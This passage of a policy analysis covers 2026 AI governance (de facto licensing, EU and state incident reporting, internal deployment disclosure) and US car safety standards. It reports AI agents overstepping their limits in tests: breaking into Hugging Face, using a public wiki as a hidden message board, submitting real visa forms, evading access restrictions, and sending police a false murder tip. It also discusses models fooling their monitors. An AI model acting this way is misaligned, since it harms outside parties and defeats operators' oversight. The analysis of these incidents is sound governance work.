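In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner develops the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and affects the release date. The action against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every other developer.

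Critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order an involuntary approval regime in practice. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, describes the Fable directive as the preclearance that the order disclaimed. Strictly, the directive was closer to a recall, since Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, and GPT-5.6 is a better example of preclearance.

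The White House official said that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer in section 3(c) means only that section 3 does not authorise it. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department appears to have acted under export law. The order can therefore be voluntary as written while another part of the government punishes a release it dislikes.

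| Feature of a licensing system | Under the order | In practice, June and July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A threshold for which models it covers | Set by the National Security Agency's director | Government acted before the framework was due |
| Permission before release | Disclaimed | OpenAI waited for a "green light" that the White House denies giving |
| A penalty for releasing anyway | None | Export controls on Anthropic's two models |
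| Published criteria for approval | None required | None published |

Courts may not always stop an agency from licensing products without a statute. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system, and that courts would quickly have frustrated an attempt. That is probably right about the order, but the directive kept Fable 5 off the market without any court ruling on it. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary provisions for judicial review, and a developer losing revenue every day has a strong reason to settle.

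OpenAI gave up the launch it wanted and said so, which is some direct evidence that pressure worked. Techopedia reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the request was voluntary in name only. Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate. TechTarget, a technology publisher, doubts that review will be optional for companies bidding for federal contracts.

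CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations under the access agreements before the administration first asked a developer to restrict a launch in advance, so testing a model does not by itself give officials control over its release. The pressure came from the government's readiness to use a different power. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but it applies less clearly to other developers. The review process covers only closed models, which their developers control tightly, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Developers that release their weights for download fall outside it.

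A real licence would also protect developers, who could normally rely on it if they met the published conditions and could challenge a refusal. Anthropic let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but lost the product three days after it. In its statement, the company supported giving government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Agencies finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so developers outside the process may not know what would satisfy the government.

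Other critics oppose government vetting no matter how well Congress designs it. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that standards should emerge from industry experience, because a licensing regime tends to end up protecting established firms. The June events give this objection some support, since large developers can send experts to Washington and small ones may not be able to. But they also weaken it, because by Anthropic's later account the industry had no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, and the company began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the government intervened. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, sees more value in the order's government benchmark, which a later mandatory system could use to decide when a model has become dangerous.

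The negotiations with Anthropic also led to a design change, though no rule dictated one. The new classifier stops the Amazon technique, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The negotiations took under three weeks, without the public comment that a regulation would have needed. That speed is an advantage when a model is already in use, but the outcome bound only one company. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models.

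Government influence over early access continued after July. CNBC reported that developers would need government approval for their lists of trusted partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although a White House official again called participation voluntary. In September the administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico.

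The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK testers had worked on Fable 5 before its June launch, so either the policy began later or the Americans had finished early enough to leave the UK time to test. The UK institute can presumably test the public versions now, as any customer can. It has no legal power to demand the versions without safeguards, so to get them it would have to persuade the developers and, in effect, the White House.

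## Laws that make AI developers report to government

The first US plan to make frontier developers report regularly to government ended before it took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which President Biden's executive order appears to have relied on a year earlier. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned a large enough training run within the next six months, or if it planned to build or buy a large enough computing cluster.

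BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days, and the company would have had 7 days to answer any follow-up questions. The rule required BIS to ask about red-teaming results and the protection of model weights, but the questions "may not be limited to" those topics. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, welcomed this breadth and expected BIS to build expertise by asking wide-ranging questions.

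OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to reply. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting in principle. OpenAI's complaint was fair because it could not know what BIS would ask next, but a fixed list of questions would have quickly gone out of date.

The plan was poorly suited to agent incidents because a planned training run triggered BIS's questions. If an agent had broken out of a test a week after its developer replied, BIS might have heard about it months later, and only if it asked. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

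### The EU's powers in order

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to ask questions and several stronger powers, all of which it uses through its AI Office. These powers took effect for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess whether a developer is complying |
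| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 93 | Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | When necessary and appropriate |

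A "systemic risk" is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a developer can incur these fines for breaking the underlying rules, and also for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a measure under Article 93, the Commission would normally hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers there binding.

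Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55. A code of practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance, sets specific deadlines. The first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm.

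### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv what the Commission's requests to AI developers contained but not who received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On safety, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also wrote to more than 30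 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the training data summary that the AI Act requires.

Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them. This saved both sides effort, but it meant the firms with the best access to officials could at first avoid a formal request, which carries fines for misleading answers. In September a Commission spokesman would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

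By October the Commission was less satisfied with informal contact. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

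Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Reading the Act to cover these incidents seems to fit the rule's purpose better, but no court has ruled on the question.

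As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation or a change to a model, or imposed a fine. Its spokesman warned on September 11 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The incident duty has led to at least some reports. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. The company also reported that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when the second report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay, as required. Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

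### California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours

SB 53 has required incident reports in California since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, will do the same from January 1, 2027. New York's legislators amended their act in early 2026 to follow California's closely, but the reporting duties still differ:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
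| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Faster duty | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Similar |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
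| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California exempts the reports from public-records requests, though the emergency office can share them with the governor, legislators and other agencies. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits.

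California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event, and New York's amended act uses much the same list. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

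These conditions explain how a developer's agents could break into another company's servers without triggering a report. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the first and third categories did not apply, and the damage was far below the threshold in the second. Whether the fourth applied is debatable, but officials decided that it did not. New York gives developers a fifth of the time to report, but that would make no difference to an incident outside the definition.

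The same event was apparently reportable under the EU's code of practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. A definition based on what the agent did will also bring in more minor events. Regulators can sort through those, but they can't examine an event that developers didn't have to report.

### The federal demand of October 2026

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

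The next day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts this and other cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in one of its tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier.

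The White House responded the same day through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had formed at the end of September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, broke the news that AI companies would have to report incidents involving their models. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, companies would also have to remedy the incidents, and the task force described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. A later warning, quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, read, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

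The statement is probably not legally binding. It named no penalty or means of enforcement, and a White House task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. An agency would need a statute authorising the demand, and section 705 of the Defense Production Act could do so only if Congress has kept the Act in force. A demand to the whole industry would presumably also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before the government could penalise anyone for ignoring it.

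Developers still have reasons to obey. The government had used export controls against Anthropic in June, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. A company that concealed an incident after such a clear warning would struggle to explain itself to either. But this pressure depends on who is in office and which company is out of favour, and it gives developers no definition, deadline or form for reporting.

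A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) supplied some of the missing detail. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent does something significant and uninstructed that breaches its operator's limits or weakens the operator's oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if an agent follows commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

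A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent under test finds a stolen password and tries to log in to an outside server, but a firewall stops the connection. If the attempt was a significant breach of the test's rules, it is a control incident. If the test ended after the agent found the password but before it could do anything, that might be a near-miss. The boundary depends on what counts as "significant", and the agencies have left a severity scale for future work.

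Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident under this definition, and the Hugging Face break-in plainly was one. The federal government now has a broader and more useful definition than California, but no law that requires anyone to report under it. The document calls all ten of its practices voluntary, including the one on notifying government. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a reporting process, which could resolve the contradiction.

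### Three delays in one false tip

In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police through an online form on July 18. It gave no name and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. The tip went to a spam folder, Wilson (2026) reported in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. That limited the harm, but it also meant the police were unlikely to discover the problem themselves.

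Anthropic detected the tip in late September and, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, notified the police on October 7. By October 10 it had turned off live internet access for its internal tests. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, but several delays were involved, and different rules affect them.

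The police did not learn of the tip for 81 days. If Anthropic found it on September 27, the company took 71 days to detect it and another 10 to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline for notifying the police would have saved a week, and a 15-day deadline would not have helped. Neither state's deadline would have applied anyway, because a false tip that hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident and both states require a report to a state office, not to the victim.

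Detection was the main problem, and a reporting deadline does very little to improve it. A deadline that starts at discovery can even give a company a slight incentive not to look. A rule requiring developers to monitor their agents' activity and review the logs within, say, a week would address the delay more directly. This would be a management-based rule. The three agencies' document recommends this kind of monitoring but does not require it.

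The last delay, from notice to remedy, was apparently short. Anthropic turned off live internet access, which is roughly what a mandate to isolate agents during testing would require, but it did so by choice and can reverse the decision. A reporting law might have prompted the same fix but would not have required any fix. Only the task force's statement purported to require a remedy as well as a report.

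### Honest reports and liability

A candid incident report can set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that these details help prevent the next incident but are equally useful to somebody who wants to sue. A company that expects punishment has a reason to write a vague report or to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. The robotaxi company Cruise left the most damaging fact out of crash reports that federal law required.

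At a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, calls this a turnaround because the task force had threatened unspecified consequences a month earlier.

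The advice gives developers limited protection. It is a recommendation to agencies, which can presumably ignore it or change their minds. It does not bind states, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack four days after the meeting. It also does not stop private plaintiffs from using a report as evidence. A cautious lawyer would probably still tell a developer to say as little as the rules allow.

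Aviation has a more limited version of this bargain. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the event involved a deliberate violation, a crime or an accident.

Something similar could work for AI developers. Government could promise not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence against the company that filed it, but could still prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. The company would remain liable for the harm. A promise of no penalty for the incident would be simpler and more attractive to developers, but it would weaken their incentive to be careful. The public account of the November advice does not make clear which promise the task force has in mind.

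GovAI, a research group on AI governance, has recommended extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. Near-misses are the best place to start offering legal protection because nobody has been harmed, so no victim loses a claim. Without that protection, developers also have little reason to report an event that outsiders would never discover.

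### Reports that need information nobody has

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure rules can require information that is impossible to collect. They add that agencies need technical expertise to work out which information matters and to verify it. For any proposal, they ask whether engineers agree on how to comply. Rules about labelling AI-generated text fail this test, for example, because experts dispute whether anyone can watermark text reliably.

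The objection is serious when a law requires developers to report how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. They have no agreed method for estimating that probability, so they would submit either a guess or several pages of qualifications. The objection has less force against incident reports, because an agent's actions can leave a record. In October, Anthropic could report a visa application from May because it could still establish what the model had done. Where such a record would otherwise be missing, a law can require developers to keep logs, which the three agencies already recommend.

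Comparing developers is harder because the number of incidents each one reports depends partly on how many hours its agents ran and how closely it monitored them. A regulator would need to know both, and would need a common scale of severity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

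Guha and colleagues' point about expertise applies to both kinds of report. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, but it must also read answers from more than 30 companies. If it lacks the staff to follow up on those answers, developers will learn that polished but uninformative answers are enough.

### Models used only inside the developer

Reporting rules that begin when a model goes on sale don't cover its earlier use inside the company. Developers now use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, sometimes long before the public can use them. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could affect every later model that depends on it.

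Existing laws partly cover developers' internal use of their models. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's code of practice requires developers to describe how they use a model in their own development work. But neither specifies what developers must disclose about that use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). A developer could comply with SB 53 by sending a summary that reveals very little.

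Charnock and colleagues propose questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would ask how long internal models work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also ask which uses the developer prohibits, and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. If a developer answered that its models work alone for a day at a time and that people review a fifth of the models' changes to training code, a regulator who doesn't understand the code could still see where an error might enter unnoticed.

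Developers have reasons to resist reporting. Figures on how much computing power goes to internal models could reveal business strategy, and rivals that saw a sharp rise might speed up their own automated research. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts, in some cases with a delay before publication. They concede that a developer's reputation could still suffer if officials dislike what they read, but this is a weak reason for secrecy because regulators need to know about worrying practices.

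Outsiders have already found problems that a developer missed. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have reported them in a quarterly summary because it did not know about them.

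## Equipment standards for cars

The United States has long told carmakers what to build as well as what to report. Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes and enforces federal motor vehicle safety standards, which specify what safety equipment a new car must have and how well it must work.

### How NHTSA makes and enforces a standard

The law requires a standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety, and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA follows the usual notice-and-comment process, includes a test procedure in its proposal, and often gives carmakers several years to redesign their vehicles. A company that objects can challenge the standard in a federal appeals court within 59 days, before anyone has tried to comply. Carmakers already fitted stability control to ordinary cars, but the standard for heavy vehicles still took just over three years to go from proposal to final rule, according to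 the Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

The maker then certifies its own car by attaching a label stating that it meets every applicable standard. It may rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of running the government's test, but it must take reasonable care, and the car must pass if NHTSA tests it. NHTSA's special order on the Cybercab concerns a certification of this kind. The agency buys a sample of new vehicles and pays laboratories to test them. If one fails, the maker must notify owners and fix the fault for free, unless it persuades NHTSA that the failure has no consequence for safety. NHTSA can test only a small part of the market, so it depends heavily on makers' fear of an expensive recall.

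### Performance standards that fix the design

The statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for "performance", but many standards dictate design as well. Standard 135, on brakes, sets a maximum stopping distance and lets engineers decide how to meet it. It also requires a foot control for the main brakes and a parking brake that works by friction. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the friction requirement comes from an older standard, whose drafters thought the parking brake might have to stop the car in an emergency. NHTSA now proposes to drop the friction requirement but still require the brake to hold the car still for five minutes on a 20 percent slope.

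The lighting standard was more restrictive. Until 1983 it allowed only sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens are one unit, while European carmakers used replaceable bulbs. It later blocked adaptive headlamps, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. In 2013 Toyota asked NHTSA to allow them, and the agency did so in 2022, after Congress ordered it to.

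An outdated standard can also stop protecting anyone. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes a tyre standard that was more than thirty years old in 2000. It was written for a type of tyre that radials had since replaced, and it fitted radials so badly that NHTSA declined to enforce it. Even the industry supported an update, but NHTSA began one only when Congress required it.

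### Airbags, 1969 to 1998

In the late 1960s few Americans wore seat belts, so NHTSA's predecessor looked for protection that would work without any action by the occupant. In 1969 it proposed requiring such "passive restraints", with the airbag as the main candidate. The deadline then moved repeatedly:

| Year | Decision | When cars had to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | First rule requiring automatic protection | 1973 |
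| 1972 | Amended rule, with seat-belt interlocks allowed in the meantime | 1975 |
| 1976 | Transportation secretary chooses a voluntary trial instead | No date |
| 1977 | New secretary restores the requirement | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | Reagan administration delays the rule, then rescinds it | No date |
| 1984 | New rule, after defeat in the Supreme Court | Model years 1987 to 1990 |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags specifically | Model year 1998 for cars, 1999 for light trucks |

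The first setback came in 1972, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* that the government had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective. Two laboratories could follow the instructions, build different dummies and get different results. The ruling blocked the requirement for airbags and automatic belts but left the interlock in place, a device that prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

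Carmakers fitted interlocks to their 1974 models, and drivers hated them. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. According to Mashaw and Harfst, safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year, but in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring them or even a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The device probably worked as intended, but NHTSA had no way to make the public accept it.

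The 1977 rule failed for a different reason. It let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and NHTSA expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 it was clear that carmakers would put automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly of a kind that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule might cost around $1 billion and do little good, so it rescinded the rule.

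In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held in 1983 that NHTSA had acted unlawfully, mainly because it had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The episode is one of the better arguments for a design mandate, because NHTSA had left the method to carmakers and they picked the cheapest device that would pass, which people could easily disable.

An unusual clause in the 1984 rule let carmakers avoid automatic protection if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws by April 1989, so the industry lobbied for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few met the conditions, and every new car had to have automatic protection from September 1989, 16 years after the first deadline. By the time Congress specifically required airbags, carmakers were already planning to fit them on both sides of the front seat in 90 percent of passenger vehicles by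 the 1995 model year.

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States through 2017, including 2,790 in that year. This is a large benefit, but the annual figure is well below the agency's 1977 forecast that passive restraints would save about 12,000 lives a year. The main reason is that far more people now wear belts, which saved an estimated 14,955 lives in 2017. Mashaw and Harfst think the long delay may well have led to deaths. They are almost certainly right, since airbags in the 1970s would have protected a mostly unbelted public, though nobody can say precisely how many lives were lost.

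Airbags also killed people, partly because of how NHTSA tested them. The main test simulated a 30-mile-per-hour crash with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and an airbag had to inflate very forcefully to pass. That force could kill a child or a short driver sitting close to the airbag, even in a minor collision. NHTSA eventually attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags, most of them in cars built before 1998. The agency changed the test in 1997 to allow gentler airbags, and in 2000 it added dummies representing small women and children.

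### Stability control and emergency braking

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995, so within a decade NHTSA could compare the crash records of models before and after they got it. Its first study, in 2004, found 35 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes among cars and 67 percent fewer among sport utility vehicles. With more data, NHTSA estimated reductions of 34 and 59 percent for the final rule in 2007.

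NHTSA phased in the rule from the 2009 model year, and it covered all new light vehicles by 2012. It combines a design mandate with a performance standard. The system must be able to brake each wheel separately, and the car must recover from a violent swerve at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering input ends, the car's rate of turn must be no more than 35 percent of its peak. NHTSA specified the equipment as well because it had no practical test for understeer, in which a car keeps going straight when the driver turns the wheel.

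NHTSA forecast that stability control would save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It credited the rule with only about 1,500 to 2,500, because carmakers already planned to fit the system to 71 percent of their 2011 models. It later estimated that stability control saved 1,949 lives in 2015, when many older cars still lacked it.

Mashaw and Harfst cite the stability control rule as an example of NHTSA writing existing industry practice into law. That is fair, but the models without stability control would probably have been mostly cheaper ones. They explain that Congress intended the 1966 law partly to protect people regardless of what they could afford.

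Stability control was well suited to a mandate because the design of wheels and brakes changes slowly, a swerve on a test track resembles the skids that kill people, and the technology had already worked on public roads. Airbags had no such record in 1970, and the test NHTSA later used for them did not represent everyone in the car.

Automatic emergency braking is a harder case. In 2024 NHTSA issued a performance standard requiring new cars to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests, including some in the dark. The industry's main trade association challenged the rule in court. Almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, but in preliminary tests the 2025 models performed poorly at high speed and in low light.

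On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to install automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

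Setting a standard ahead of the available technology can make sense, because a firm deadline gives carmakers a reason to improve the technology. But they have less reason to hurry if they expect the deadline to move, as it often did for airbags.

### The retreat from rules to recalls

Congress created NHTSA mainly to write standards, and gave it power over recalls almost as an afterthought. Mashaw and Harfst, two legal scholars who have studied NHTSA since the 1980s, argue that the agency reversed these priorities. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980, while rulemaking nearly stopped. NHTSA reported in 2004 that no major new standard for passenger cars had taken effect between 1974 and 1986.

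They attribute this to an American "legal culture" that is suspicious of general rules imposed in advance but comfortable with making a company repair a defective product. NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, but NHTSA was requiring the technology because few cars had it yet, and manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply. In recall cases, by contrast, NHTSA could win by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles, without having to prove that anyone had crashed.

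The change mattered because a recall repairs a faulty part but cannot require a new kind of protection. In a large federal study published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 130 of 5,471 crashes, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than a defect. NHTSA returned to making rules around 2000, often because Congress told it to, but Mashaw and Harfst find that it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting or that other countries already required. Carmakers had little reason to sue over such rules, which also had less effect.

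Coglianese, whose work with Lazer supplied the test for choosing regulatory instruments, disputes this account. He told the Senate in 2013 that the data did not support claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counts of rules are a poor measure of an agency's performance. This seems right, because a count gives a rule requiring airbags the same weight as a rule, also ordered by Congress, that moved a tyre's identification number to the outside of the tyre.

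They also cite a 2011 econometric study that is some evidence against their view of recalls. It estimated that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about ten percent on average.

The evidence for a slowdown in major standards after 1974 is strong, but it is harder to show that the courts caused the slowdown. Mashaw and Harfst themselves describe other causes of the later quiet period from 1987 to 2002, including White House reviews, agency leaders with little enthusiasm for its mission, and a powerful congressman who blocked attempts to revive rulemaking.

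Recalls may also be more useful for automated cars than for ordinary ones. When software does the driving, a driving mistake can be a product defect, so NHTSA can use a recall to correct the kinds of errors that human drivers used to make.

### Cars without a driver

Most vehicle standards were written for cars with a human driver. A carmaker that leaves out the pedals and mirrors can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It can qualify by showing that the standards prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption must also be in the public interest.

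The route has been slow. Insurance Journal reports that NHTSA spent years reviewing several petitions without acting. General Motors applied in 2018 for a car without a steering wheel and later for a different vehicle, the Origin. It gave up on the Origin in 2024, partly because of uncertainty about the rules.

Zoox certified its own robotaxi in 2022. In 2025 NHTSA let it run demonstrations without charging passengers, but required it to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all federal standards, according to Just Auto. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption that August. The agency asked for public comments in March 2026 and granted the exemption in July, about eleven months after the application. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, windscreen wipers and lights, and runs until July 31, 2028.

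In return, Zoox accepted duties that other robotaxi companies do not have. It must report additional information about crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. It cannot sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can change the operating conditions as the technology develops, and Morrison told Reuters that it could withdraw the exemption if major safety problems appeared (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). NHTSA gave up some control over the design in exchange for more information and a quick way to stop the vehicles.

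Carmakers do not always want exemptions that require them to report more. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, that would have offered possible exemptions to companies willing to report and disclose more, but withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected very few to join. The carmakers' alliance had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most applicants. Zoox had a stronger reason to accept conditions because it could not legally charge for rides without an exemption.

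Morrison says the equipment in the Zoox vehicle exceeds what a compliant car would need. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there was "no data behind the promises", according to the Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Zoox asked for parts of its application to be kept confidential, and the public file contains redacted versions.

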